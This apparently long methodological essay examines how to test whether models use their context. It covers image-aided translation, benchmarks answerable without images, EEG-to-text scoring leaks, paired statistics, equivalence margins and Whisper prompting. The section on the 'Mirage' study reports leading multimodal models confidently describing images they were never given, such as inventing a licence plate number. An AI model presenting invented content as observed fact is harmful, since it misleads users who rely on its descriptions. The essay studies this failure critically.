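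Hiding the main nouns, about a quarter of all words, had a much larger effect. The right image then raised the score by up to 4.2 points over the text-only system, and replacing it with a wrong one lowered the score by up to 9.7 points. In another experiment, Caglayan and colleagues kept only the first few words of each caption. The benefit and harm below are calculated with the separate text-only system as the no-context condition.

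| Words kept | Score with right image | B | H | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 | 32.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| First 6 | 42.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| First 12 | 64.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| First 20 | 70.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| All | 70.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The same design thus seems to rely on images very little or quite heavily, depending on how much the text reveals. But Caglayan and colleagues also hid the words during training, so each row describes a different trained model. The experiment shows that the design can learn to use images when it has to, but not that a model trained on whole captions would use the image if a word were missing later. Systems they trained on wrong images from the start scored about the same as text-only systems, so a wrong image can lower a model's score only if the model has already learned to rely on images.

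Hidden words are artificial, but simultaneous translation removes words in the ordinary course of the task. *Towards Multimodal Simultaneous Neural Machine Translation* (2020) varied how many words the system received before it began. These are its BLEU scores for English to German, again with a separate text-only system:

| Words before starting | Right image | No image | Wrong image | B | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
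| 1 | 19.90 | 19.18 | 8.19 | 0.72 | 10.99 |
| 3 | 28.75 | 28.22 | 26.78 | 0.53 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 31.48 | 30.38 | 31.08 | 1.10 | −0.70 |
| 7 | 32.14 | 31.72 | 32.04 | 0.42 | −0.32 |
| Whole sentence | 34.84 | 34.64 | 34.40 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The gap in score between right and wrong images shrinks from 11.7 points to 0.4. Nearly all of the 11.7-point gap comes from wrong images lowering the score. After one word, the system relies heavily on the image, but the right image makes it less than a point better than a system without one.

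That left a puzzle about whole sentences. Several groups had reported that images improved translation even there, where the text seemed sufficient. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Good for Misconceived Reasons*, built systems in which they could read off how much the image contributed. A gate, a set of learned numbers between 0 and 1, multiplied the image information before the system added it to the text:

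combined = text + gate × image

The gate averaged about 0.5 early in training but had fallen below one ten-billionth on every Multi30K test set by the end, so the model was effectively ignoring the image. Even so, on one English–German test set, a system with image input scored 41.96 BLEU, compared with 41.02 for a text-only system.

Wu and colleagues then trained the same system with random noise in place of image features, and it scored 41.53. Across three designs, three test sets and two languages, the image versions beat the text-only system in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the noise versions beat it in 13. They concluded that the gains came from regularisation, meaning that the extra input kept the system from overfitting, much as random words did in the earlier study of translation with the previous sentence as context. Weight decay, a standard technique that penalises large weights, helped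 the text-only system about as much.

Their paper also shows how a weak baseline can make images appear to help. The usual text-only model, with 49 million parameters, overfitted the small dataset and scored 38.33, lower than two published systems that also used images, which scored 39.7 and 39.8. A text-only model with 2.6 million parameters scored 41.02, higher than both.

When Wu and colleagues hid about 45% of the words, noise could no longer substitute for images. The text-only system scored 11.39. The gated system scored 11.40 with noise and 14.79 with images. A second system, which retrieved related images itself, scored 12.08 with noise and 16.67 with those images.

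Li and colleagues next looked for sentences that need the image for translation even when no words are hidden. They used Turkish, which has one pronoun for "he" and "she", machine-translating English captions into Turkish and training systems to translate them back. Their dataset, AmbigCaps, has 109,440 gendered pronouns in 91,601 sentences, compared with 4,181 in 31,014 for Multi30K. Wrong images lowered BLEU by 1.7 to 2.1 points on AmbigCaps and made almost no difference on Multi30K.

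Li and colleagues also took systems trained on Multi30K and tested them on Multisense, a set of captions whose verbs have several possible translations. Giving the systems the wrong images again made no substantial difference. This result is more informative than the ones on Multi30K, because here the images could have helped. It suggests that the systems had never learned to use images, although some of the verb meanings were rare or missing in their training data.

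Even on AmbigCaps, the measured benefit of the image depends on how strong the text-only baseline is. When Ji and colleagues trained the same kinds of system for longer, the text-only score rose from 35.71 to 37.60 and the image-reading score from 36.68 to 38.06, so the benefit fell from 0.97 to 0.46 points. They then added a training objective that rewards the system for predicting the translation better with the intact image than with a corrupted one. This raised the image-reading score to 39.40 and the benefit to 1.80 points.

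Futeral and colleagues built a test set, CoMMuTE, in which the right answer depends on the picture. It has 155 ambiguous English sentences, each with two images and two translations. For instance, "glasses" becomes "verres" in French beside a picture of drinking glasses and "lunettes" beside a picture of spectacles. The system is given one image at a time and must assign the matching translation a higher probability. A text-only system ranks the two translations the same way for both images, so it scores exactly 50%.

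Three earlier image-reading systems scored 50.0%, 50.1% and 50.2% for French. Futeral and colleagues' system, VGAMT, scored 67.1% for French, 59.0% for German and 55.6% for Czech. A system with no image gets only one of the two images right for each sentence, so a score of 67.1% means that VGAMT got both right for at least 34% of the sentences.

On the main Multi30K test set, VGAMT and its text-only counterpart both scored 67.2 BLEU, so the older benchmark could not distinguish a system that used images from one that had none. It could even give a higher score to a model that made worse use of images. When Futeral and colleagues trained VGAMT without the task of filling in missing words from the picture, its Multi30K score rose to 67.7 while its CoMMuTE score fell to 52.0%.

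### High scores without any image

The same problem has since appeared in much larger models. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026) reports how leading models respond to questions about images that were not supplied. It defines a mirage as a response that describes the missing image without any sign of doubt. On 200 such questions from 20 fields, the tested models did this more than 60% of the time on average. For example, when asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave one and said the plate was from Texas.

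Asadi and colleagues then ran GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks of image and video understanding, three of them medical. They ran each benchmark twice with the same prompts, once with the images and once without. Their "mirage score" is the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

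Guessing inflates this ratio. On four-option questions, a model that scores 50% with images and 25% without them keeps half of its accuracy, although random guessing would also score 25%. On a yes/no benchmark such as VQA-RAD, one of the six, a model with a perfect score with images would keep half of it by guessing without them. Asadi and colleagues give the counts needed to correct for this for three models and three benchmarks. The last column subtracts the chance rate from both accuracies before dividing.

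| Benchmark | Model | With images (%) | Without (%) | Share kept (%) | Corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, 4 options | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63 | 45 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 73 | 57 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55 | 35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, 5 options | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67 | 52 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 75 | 64 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49 | 31 |
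| MicroVQA, 5 options | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71 | 57 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 71 | 57 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47 | 25 |

The average share falls from 63% to 47%. That is still high for benchmarks meant to measure vision, so the main finding holds in a weaker form. By these counts, however, images added more accuracy than Gemini 3 Pro achieved without them on both MicroVQA (36.7 points, compared with 32.1 without images) and MedXpertQA-MM (39.9, compared with 37.9). This contradicts Asadi and colleagues' statement that accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy that images added for every pairing of model and benchmark.

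A model that can answer without the image may still use the image when it has one. GPT-5.1 scored 28 points higher on MMMU-Pro with the images than without them, so it must have used them on at least some questions. But the comparison doesn't show whether it used them on the questions it answered correctly both times. Asadi and colleagues "do not claim that models never use images", only that current benchmarks often can't distinguish visual understanding from inference without vision. *Mirage Probes* (June 2026), a follow-up, also concedes that the output alone doesn't show whether a model relied on an image it was given, so it uses the similarity between answers with and without the image as a proxy. Substituting an image that supports a different answer would be a more direct test, because a model that uses the image should change its answer.

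ReXVQA is a very large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the public questions with the images removed. On held-out questions it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that the benchmark's questions and options contain patterns that predict the answers. The other models had not had this training and may not have found those patterns, so the result is only weak evidence about them. A small trained model is also a stricter screening tool than an untrained one, because it can find patterns that an untrained model may miss.

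Asadi and colleagues also compared two ways of running the no-image condition. In one, GPT-5.1 received only the question. In the other, the prompt added that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. The instruction to guess lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 did better without the instruction in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in two distinct modes, but the inference is shaky because the added text also asked the model to give its reason for the chosen answer. Even so, a screening run that tells the model to guess can miss items it would answer correctly if given only the question.

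#### The B-Clean remedy

Asadi and colleagues propose a screening method called B-Clean. Every model in a comparison first answers the whole benchmark without images. The researcher then removes each question that at least one model got right and compares the models on the rest, with images included. An optional step trains a text-only model on the removed questions and on any public training data, and also removes whatever that model can answer. Without the optional step, B-Clean removed 74–77% of the questions in the three benchmarks in the table.

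B-Clean must have removed some questions because a model guessed correctly. If no question could be answered without its image and the three models guessed independently, at least one model would still be right on 1 − (3/4)³ = 58% of four-option questions and 1 − (4/5)³ = 49% of five-option questions, and B-Clean would remove them all. Real models tend to make the same guesses, which lowers these figures, but many of the discarded questions were probably sound.

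The method also distorts scores on the questions it keeps. GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random choice. Only 240 questions remained, so chance may account for part of the shortfall. But B-Clean keeps only questions that the model answered incorrectly from the text alone. If the model tends to repeat those answers when it sees the image, it will score below chance, and if it always repeats them, it will score zero. Questions with a mistake in the answer key are also more likely to remain. Asadi and colleagues rightly warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute.

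They put more weight on the rankings, which changed on two of the three benchmarks. In both cases, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places. On MMMU-Pro, the two models finished 1.1 points apart on 428 questions, a difference of about five answers, and on MedXpertQA-MM they had started only 0.4 points apart. Neither change is strong evidence of which model interprets images better.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (October 2026) measured how much questions in ten domains depend on their images. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. The accuracy gain from images ranged from 1.2 percentage points in one domain to 77.3 in another. A wrong-image test in the first domain would probably show no effect, whether or not the model used the image, so a single average across all ten domains would be hard to interpret.

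The paper also proposes how such models arise. If the text predicts most answers in the training data, a model that ignores the image has a training loss close to the minimum. More data of the same kind can't correct this, because a model that uses the image does only about as well on it. Training data also never contain missing or mismatched images, so training doesn't penalise a model for inventing an image. The gate that closed during training in Wu and colleagues' translation systems is a small example of the same process.

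### When the scoring gives the answer away

The evaluation itself can also introduce redundancy. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examined systems meant to reconstruct a sentence from the electrical brain activity of a person reading it, recorded through the scalp by electroencephalography (EEG). To test whether the systems used the recordings, Jo and colleagues replaced them with random numbers.

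A system built on the language model BART scored 39.31 on real brain recordings and 39.34 on noise when tested with the scoring method of an influential earlier study. The measure was BLEU-1, which counts single words in common with the true sentence. Such a system writes one word at a time, choosing each based on the words before it. In real use, the system wrote those previous words itself, but the earlier study supplied the correct ones at every step, a technique called teacher forcing that is normal in training. A language model given the true beginning of a sentence can guess many of the next words without any brain signal.

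When Jo and colleagues made the system continue from its own words, its score fell to about a third of its earlier level, 13.69 with recordings and 13.87 with noise. Given a reader's brain activity during a lukewarm film review, the system now produced a sentence about someone elected to the US House of Representatives in 1946. The leak had inflated the scores, but it can't fully explain why recordings and noise scored alike, because they still did without it. A system both trained and tested on noise also did just as well as one trained on recordings. These results suggest that the systems had learned nothing useful from the EEG data.

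Supplying previous words is a problem when they contain the information that should have come from the input under test. CoMMuTE also supplies previous words, since it measures the probability a system assigns to each word of two ready-made translations. This does no harm, because the system scores both translations in the same way and nothing in the text indicates which one fits the picture.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the noise comparison on the same public recordings with eight models. They too found no statistical difference, with or without the leak. They suspected the data, because EEG signals drift from hour to hour and nobody in the public recordings read the same sentence again in a later session. So they recorded two people over eight days as they silently recalled sentences, 4 or 16 times each. They also replaced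 the measure of words in common with the correlation between numerical representations of the recording and the sentence.

With both the new recordings and the new measure, the BART-based system reached a correlation of 14.92% for EEG, against 5.96% for noise. With the new measure on the old recordings, the correlations were 5.98% for EEG and 5.96% for noise. With the old measure on the new recordings, BLEU-1 was 14.36 for EEG and 14.18 for noise. Only the combination showed a clear difference, so the earlier null results may have come partly from tests that could not have detected a weak signal.

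The results call for caution for reasons beyond having only two participants. In one analysis, performance improved as the training data covered more of the test sentences, but stopped improving when Zhang and colleagues added other sentences. The systems may therefore be recognising sentences from their training data, which is much easier than decoding new ones. The noise control is also doubtful. For all eight models, the noise correlations on the new data match those on the old data to two decimal places, although the sentences are different and in another language. This suggests that Zhang and colleagues reused the old noise scores instead of rerunning the control.

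## Choosing a measure and the number of items

The second EEG study found a difference on its new recordings with one measure but not with another. This can happen in any mismatched-context test, because a model may use its context in a way that one measure detects and another misses. Even a good measure needs enough items to separate the effect from noise.

### Five measures

Suppose again that a speaker says "warfarin", the matched prompt c lists warfarin, and the mismatched prompt c′ lists heparin. In the table, y is the correct output, ŷ(c) is the model's output with context c, and w is the wrong output that c′ implies.

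| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | S(c) − S(c′) | How much accuracy falls |
| Share of answers that change | share of items with ŷ(c) ≠ ŷ(c′) | How often the transcripts differ |
| Following rate | share of items with ŷ(c′) = w | How often the model writes "heparin" |
| Score on context-dependent parts | the average score again, over those parts only | How much accuracy on drug names falls |
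| Change in log-probability | L(c) − L(c′), where L is the average log-probability of y | How much less likely "warfarin" becomes |

The average score measures how much a wrong context lowers performance overall, but gains on some items cancel losses on others. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives an idea of how much this can hide. It compared models with compressed versions of themselves in 1,707 pairings of model and task. The two versions had exactly the same accuracy in 145 pairings, but in 128 of those they got different items right.

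One measure is the share of answers that change when the context changes. For a safety classifier, this is the share of verdicts that flip with the policy. This measure doesn't show whether the changes were for the better, and a model that answers erratically will score high without using its context at all. The result also depends on what counts as a change. "Warfarin, 5 mg" and "warfarin 5 mg" differ only in form, so a researcher should standardise the text before comparing answers. Counting only changes between right and wrong avoids that problem but misses changes from one wrong answer to another.

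The rate at which a model follows a mismatched prompt needs a baseline, because a speech recogniser can transcribe "warfarin" as "heparin" without any prompt. If F is the share of items on which the output is w, the wrong answer implied by the mismatched context, then the part due to the prompt is F(mismatched) − F(none). This measure works only when the wrong context implies a particular answer, and a randomly reassigned context often doesn't.

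### Tracing a remembered fact

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, counted item by item whether AI agents used a fact supplied from memory. The agents learned the fact, such as an agreed refund, in one session and needed it in a later one. In the hardest tasks, the user had revised the fact in between, and only the latest value was correct. One memory system, which searched past sessions for passages similar in meaning to the current task, supplied the latest value in 55 episodes. The agent, running on GPT-4.1 mini, acted on that value in 30 of them.

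An agent can fail because the search missed the fact or because it had the fact and didn't use it, and the success rate alone doesn't separate the two. Counting only episodes where the fact was present isolates the second kind of failure. Lucky guesses are unlikely to have inflated the figure of 30, because agents without memory never succeeded on the tasks that depended on earlier sessions.

The rate of 55% is still rough because it comes from only 55 episodes, which gives a 95% interval of about 42% to 67%. To decide whether the agent had used the value, a program searched for it in the agent's commands. A person labelled 100 episodes without seeing the program's results, and the labels matched those results in 93. In the other seven, the program had missed a use, typically because the agent had reformatted the value, so the true rate is probably somewhat higher.

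The agent may also have used its memory in some of the other 25 episodes. The search often returned the old and new values side by side, with nothing to show which was current. An agent that acted on the old value did use its memory, and a following rate for old values would have counted those cases separately. Agents can also recall a fact and decide not to act on it. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.8 quoted the remembered refund amounts and then asked for a supervisor's confirmation, which a measure based on actions would count as not using memory.

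### When context affects only a few words

Often the context matters for only a small part of the output. If names are 5% of the words and the right list cuts their error rate from 30% to 24%, the overall error rate changes by

0.05 × (30 − 24) = 0.3 points

although a fifth of the errors on names have disappeared. The same dilution occurs in a test set where few items need the context, but here it happens inside each item.

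Dilution also makes the effect harder to distinguish from noise. Suppose a test set has 10,000 words, 500 of them names. The list corrects 50 names and introduces errors in 20, a net improvement of 30, while 200 other words change at random, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. If the changes are independent, the standard error of the net change is about the square root of the number of changes. For names alone that is √70, or 8.4, so the improvement is 3.6 standard errors from zero. For all words it is √270, or 16.4, so the same improvement is only 1.8 standard errors from zero, below the usual significance threshold of about 2.

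In translation from English to German, "it" becomes "er", "sie" or "es" depending on the gender of a noun that may be in an earlier sentence. In *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021) scored English–German systems on general translation quality and on whether they preferred the right pronoun to a wrong one.

| Context given to the system | BLEU | Right pronoun (%) |
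|---|---|---|
| None | 35.10 | 46.57 |
| Previous German sentence | 35.22 | 76.79 |
| Previous English and German sentences | 34.47 | 80.33 |

Context makes little difference to BLEU scores, and the system with the most context has the lowest of the three. That same system has the highest pronoun score. The systems were trained separately, and the pronoun scores come from a different test set, made up of sentences that need context. The table therefore can't show how much of one system's BLEU score depends on context, but it does show that BLEU is a poor measure of how well a system handles pronouns.

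A researcher who scores only the names or pronouns can miss errors the prompt causes elsewhere, such as a listed name that the recogniser inserts where nobody said it. It is safer to report the overall score as well, and to decide before the run which words count as context-dependent.

### Changes in probability

A context can affect a model without changing what it writes. Suppose the recogniser gives "warfarin" a probability of 0.95 with the matched prompt and 0.75 with the heparin prompt. It writes "warfarin" both times, so the other four measures show nothing. The change in log-probability is

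log p(y | x, c) − log p(y | x, c′) = log 0.95 − log 0.75 = 0.24

using natural logarithms. For a longer output, the log-probability is the sum over its words, each given the words before it.

Fernandes and colleagues built a measure of this kind, conditional cross-mutual information, or CXMI. It is the average gain in the log-probability of the correct output from adding the context:

CXMI = average over items of [log p(y | x, c) − log p(y | x)]

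CXMI is the benefit B with average log-probability as the score. It is positive when the context makes the reference translation more likely and negative when the context makes it less likely. CXMI measures the information a model gets from its context, which can be far less than the context contains, so it is zero if the model ignores even a very informative context.

Fernandes and colleagues computed both probabilities with one model, which they trained with varying amounts of context so that it could translate with or without it. This avoids the problems with both no-context scores used for the drawing programs. Adding one previous sentence brought most of the gain, and adding more brought little. To check the measure, they compared each item's gain with whether context had turned a wrong choice into a right one. The correlation was about 0.37 for German pronouns, 0.32 for French pronouns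 and 0.21 for consistent French word choice, so CXMI is only loosely related to visible use of context.

Like any benefit, CXMI includes the effect of having any context at all. Putting a mismatched context in the second term gives the content effect instead. A follow-up, *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021), extends the measure to single sentences and words, which can help researchers find words that depend on context. Those words should come from separate data, because picking the words with the largest gains and then averaging those same gains would exaggerate the effect.

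Log-probabilities have drawbacks too. Many commercial services don't provide them for a chosen output. A few items on which the correct output becomes extremely unlikely can dominate the average. A change of 0.24 that never alters a transcript is evidence that the model uses its context, but it may not matter to a developer.

### Comparing the same items

Since every item runs under every condition, the analysis should compare each item with itself. Suppose 500 questions give these invented results:

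| | Right with mismatched | Wrong with mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| Right with matched | 320 | 30 |
| Wrong with matched | 25 | 125 |

Accuracy is 70% with matched context and 69% with mismatched. With a for the 30 items that are right only with matched context, b for the 25 that are right only with mismatched, and n for the number of items, the difference is

(a − b) / n = 5 / 500 = 1.0 point

and its standard error is

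√(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n = √54.95 / 500 = 1.5 points

The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy extends 1.96 standard errors either side of it, from −1.9 to 3.9 points. Accuracy looks equal, even though 55 items changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

The 445 items with the same result in both conditions add no noise to the difference. If the researcher had used a separate set of 500 questions for each condition, the standard error would have been 2.9 points, and they would have needed almost four times as many questions to match the precision of the paired design. In Singh's data, separate sets would have required 2.3 to 14.7 times as many questions, depending on the benchmark.

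A paired analysis is possible only if the records link each item's results across conditions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an experiment with 5,000 items in which results were available for each condition but not linked by item across conditions. The comparison therefore had to use the averages of three runs, although a paired analysis would have needed no further model calls. Each saved output should be labelled with its item, condition and run.

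Several wrong contexts for one question don't make several independent items, because an easy question tends to be easy in all of them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this problem for paraphrases with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data. Each sample is made up of whole questions with all their paraphrases. When the score counts words, the bootstrap should likewise draw whole recordings with all their words.

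### How many items would change anyway

Many models choose their words partly at random, so some answers would change if the same prompt ran twice. The context may therefore not have caused all 55 changes. Running each condition at least twice shows how many answers change by chance.

Let p be the chance that the model gets an item right with matched context, and p′ the chance with mismatched. Two matched runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two mismatched runs with probability 2p′(1 − p′). A matched run and a mismatched run disagree with probability p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

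(p − p′)²

If rerunning either prompt changes the result on about 40 of the 500 items, switching contexts changes 15 more, or 3% of the items. The square root of 0.03 is 0.17, so switching contexts typically moves the chance of a right answer by about 17 percentage points, up on some items and down on others. If a rerun changes the result on about 55 items, there is no sign that the context affected which items the model got right.

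For a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, paraphrases of the matched prompt are a better comparison than reruns, because its answers may still change with the wording.

Repeated runs also make the estimate more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise in a model's answers from the noise due to the choice of questions, and finds that the noise in the answers is typically larger. In the invented example, averaging four runs per condition would cut the standard error from 1.5 points to 1.0. More runs would not bring it below about 0.8, because the 500 questions are a sample.

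### Averaging scores, not predictions

Repeats can bias a comparison if the researcher combines them differently in different conditions. Liang and colleagues made this mistake in one analysis of their probes and corrected it. They had shuffled the internal signals 20 times, averaged the 20 resulting predictions, and scored the average, but they had scored the probe with the real signals without any such averaging.

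Averaging predictions improves scores such as log loss, the negative log of the probability given to the true outcome, because these scores penalize confident mistakes heavily. Suppose two shuffled controls give the true outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their log losses are 0.11 and 2.30, an average of 1.20. Averaging the predictions first gives a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. A real signal that led to a probability of 0.4 would have a loss of 0.92, which is better than the controls' average loss but worse than the loss of their averaged prediction.

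The error made the control look too good, so it could have hidden a real effect. Liang and colleagues reran the analysis with a separate score for each shuffle. A mismatched-context test would have the same problem if a researcher compared a majority vote over 20 wrong prompts with a single run of the right one. Picking the best of several prompts in only one condition is unfair for a similar reason.

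### Why "not significant" does not mean "no difference"

The 95% interval in the example includes zero, so the difference of 1.0 point is not statistically significant. The interval also includes a loss of 3 points, so the result doesn't show that the wrong context had no effect, although many researchers would report it that way. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* that such a result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the sample was too small or too noisy to detect one.

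How seriously to take the second possibility depends on the test's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size. At this rate of changed items, a test with 500 questions has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 4.2 points, but only a 27% chance of detecting one of 2 points.

The difference to use in this calculation is the smallest one that would matter. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against computing power from the observed difference to judge whether a result is true. A small observed difference always gives low power, so computing power this way adds nothing to the original test.

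### Testing for equivalence

Supporting a claim of no meaningful difference requires an equivalence test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the common version, two one-sided tests. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, then tests whether the data reject a true difference above the margin and, separately, one below minus the margin. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the researcher can treat the difference as small enough to ignore. Checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies wholly inside the margin is equivalent.

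In the example, the 90% interval runs from −1.4 to 3.4 points. With a margin of 2 points the test fails, because the true difference could be as large as 3.4. Combining this test with the ordinary one gives four possible conclusions:

| 90% interval inside the margin | 95% interval excludes zero | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Any difference is too small to matter |
| Yes | Yes | There is a difference, but it is too small to matter |
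| No | Yes | There is a difference, and it may matter |
| No | No | The data are inconclusive |

The example is inconclusive. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, has results of the second kind. Four models scored detectably higher in one language than the other, but by at most 4.8 points, well within the benchmark's margin of 10.

Whether a result counts as equivalent depends on the margin. Tomek and colleagues suggest choosing it by asking what result would change a decision, and they want authors to justify the choice openly. For a mismatched-context test, the margin for harm should be small compared with what the context can contribute. With a margin of 2 points, the first reward model in the study of maths solutions might have lost its entire contribution and still passed as equivalent. *The Deterministic Horizon* acknowledges a similar problem, since its margin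 of 5 points was as large as the effect that margin was meant to help rule out.

Few researchers set a margin. Singh audited 16 published claims that compression leaves a model's quality essentially unchanged and found none with a margin stated in advance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the tightest margin that the data support, 3.4 points in the example, so readers can apply their own standard.

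### Incoherent documents with equivalent scores

In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) ran an equivalence test with a deliberately wrong context on human raters and automatic metrics rather than on a model. Ten professional translators scored English–Korean translations sentence by sentence, on a 100-point scale, with the whole document in view. Some translated documents came entirely from one system, while others mixed sentences from different systems, so names, terms and tone could change from one sentence to the next.

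The incoherent documents scored 1.0 point higher. The 90% interval for coherent minus incoherent was −2.05 to 0.04, inside the 3-point margin that Kim and colleagues had set in advance. All 14 automatic metrics passed similar tests. A separate check ruled out the explanation that nobody could notice the incoherence. When three raters had to pick which passage in each of 102 pairs read as the work of a single translator, they picked the coherent one 87.3% of the time.

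A margin of 3 points is wide for this purpose. When Kim and colleagues ranked the nine systems and a human translator on coherent documents, eight of the nine gaps between adjacent scores were smaller than 3 points. They also claim that the raters' rankings of the systems were nearly identical for the two kinds of document. The agreement was 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match, but the lower end of its interval was 0.54, below their preset minimum of 0.667.

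Sentence-by-sentence scores may not capture whether a translation model uses the surrounding document to keep its terms consistent. The scores could then stay the same when the document is mismatched, even though the model relies on it, so researchers should score consistency directly.

### How many items to run

For an equivalence test with an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero, Lakens's formula for paired data gives

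n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × v / m²

Here m is the margin and v is the variance of the difference on a single item, which is close to the share of items that change between right and wrong. With v = 55/500 = 0.11 and m = 0.02, n is about 2,360.

The 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each test. The 1.282 comes from splitting the 20% chance of failure equally between the two sides, since the interval can cross the margin on either one. Singh's tables instead use 0.842, which assigns the whole 20% to one side. That gives about 1,700 items here, but with 1,700 the chance of passing is only about 60%. Singh's counts need to be about 39% higher to reach the stated 80%.

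Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number of items needed to about 9,400. The test also needs more items if the true difference isn't quite zero. If wrong context lowers the score by 1 point and the margin is 2, it needs about 6,800. A benchmark's difficulty is a poor guide to v. In Singh's data, 14.0% of items typically changed on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, and 4.8% on the harder GPQA. A small pilot with the actual model and contexts gives a better estimate. If items are scarce, four runs per condition would reduce the requirement in the example to about 1,070 items, but would take more model calls in total.

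To support a claim of selective use, a study must detect a benefit and show that any harm is within the margin. At the same rate of changed items, detecting a 3-point benefit with 80% probability requires about 960 items. The equivalence test on harm requires 2,360, so it determines the size of the study.

These formulas describe idealised tests, but a researcher can check a real analysis by planting an effect of known size in the data. Liang and colleagues did this after removing the false gains from their comparison of probes. They implanted a weak signal in two settings, and the repaired comparison missed it in all 20 trials of each. Another test on the same data found it in 11 trials in one setting and 10 in the other. The repaired comparison no longer gave false positives, but a negative result from it was little evidence that a signal of that size was absent.

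## Checking that the context reaches the model

A test with enough items and a suitable measure can still find no effect simply because the software never passed the context to the model. A user of vLLM, an open-source program for running models, reported in the forum thread *Is the prompt parameter in the OpenAI Transcription API supported by vLLM?* that changing the prompt seemed to have no effect on transcripts. The user had tried two speech recognisers, Whisper and Voxtral, and the posted answer was that both support prompts. But in code that vLLM has published for Voxtral, the function that builds the model's input receives the prompt but passes on only the recording, the language and the model's name.

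With this code, Voxtral gets the same input whether the prompt is right, wrong or missing. Benefit and harm are then both zero, and the researcher gets no warning. The first step after a null result is therefore to check that the context reached the model. The software may have dropped the context, cut it short, or put it in the wrong place for that model.

### How Whisper reads a prompt

Whisper transcribes long recordings in 30-second segments, writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Prompting the Hidden Talent of Web-Scale Speech Models for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2023) lists what the model receives before it starts on a segment, in order: a marker for earlier text, the earlier text itself, a marker for the start of the transcript, the language, the task and a timestamp setting. During training, the earlier text was the transcript of the preceding segment. A custom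 prompt goes in the same position.

OpenAI did not train Whisper to follow instructions. OpenAI's *Whisper prompting guide* (2023) warns that a request to format lists in a certain way will not work, because Whisper imitates a prompt's style instead of obeying it. People also rarely say something like "This is about automotive repair" just before talking about the topic. Such a description might still help as a prompt, but a passage of natural speech on the same topic is closer to Whisper's training data.

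Whisper also reads only the last 224 tokens of a prompt, and the software discards the rest without warning. Rare words take several tokens each, so a list of them is limited to about 70 words, according to *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (Jogi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a 300-token prompt starts with "Drug: warfarin" and continues with a clinic's standard vocabulary, and the mismatched version changes only the drug's name. Whisper then receives the same text in both conditions, because the name is cut off. *Whisper: Courtside Edition* (2026), which describes a system that writes prompts for basketball commentary, advises putting the most valuable words near the end.

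For long recordings, the original Whisper code supported a custom prompt only for the first segment, as the developer patrickvonplaten (2024) noted when adding an option to prompt every segment in another version of the software. hardikkgupta (2025) proposed a similar option for vLLM that would prompt only the first chunk by default. A ten-minute recording has about 20 segments. If a prompt lowers the error rate by 10 points in the first segment and doesn't affect the others, the overall error rate falls by about half a point.

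### Inspecting the input and the raw output

The most direct check is to convert the final token sequence back into text just before it enters the model. A user in the forum thread *Adding prompt / context to Whisper with Huggingface Transformers* did this for a French prompt. The decoded text showed the marker for earlier text followed by the whole prompt, as it should. A researcher can do the same for a few items in each condition, including the one with the longest context. The context should be complete and in the right slot, and nothing else should differ between conditions.

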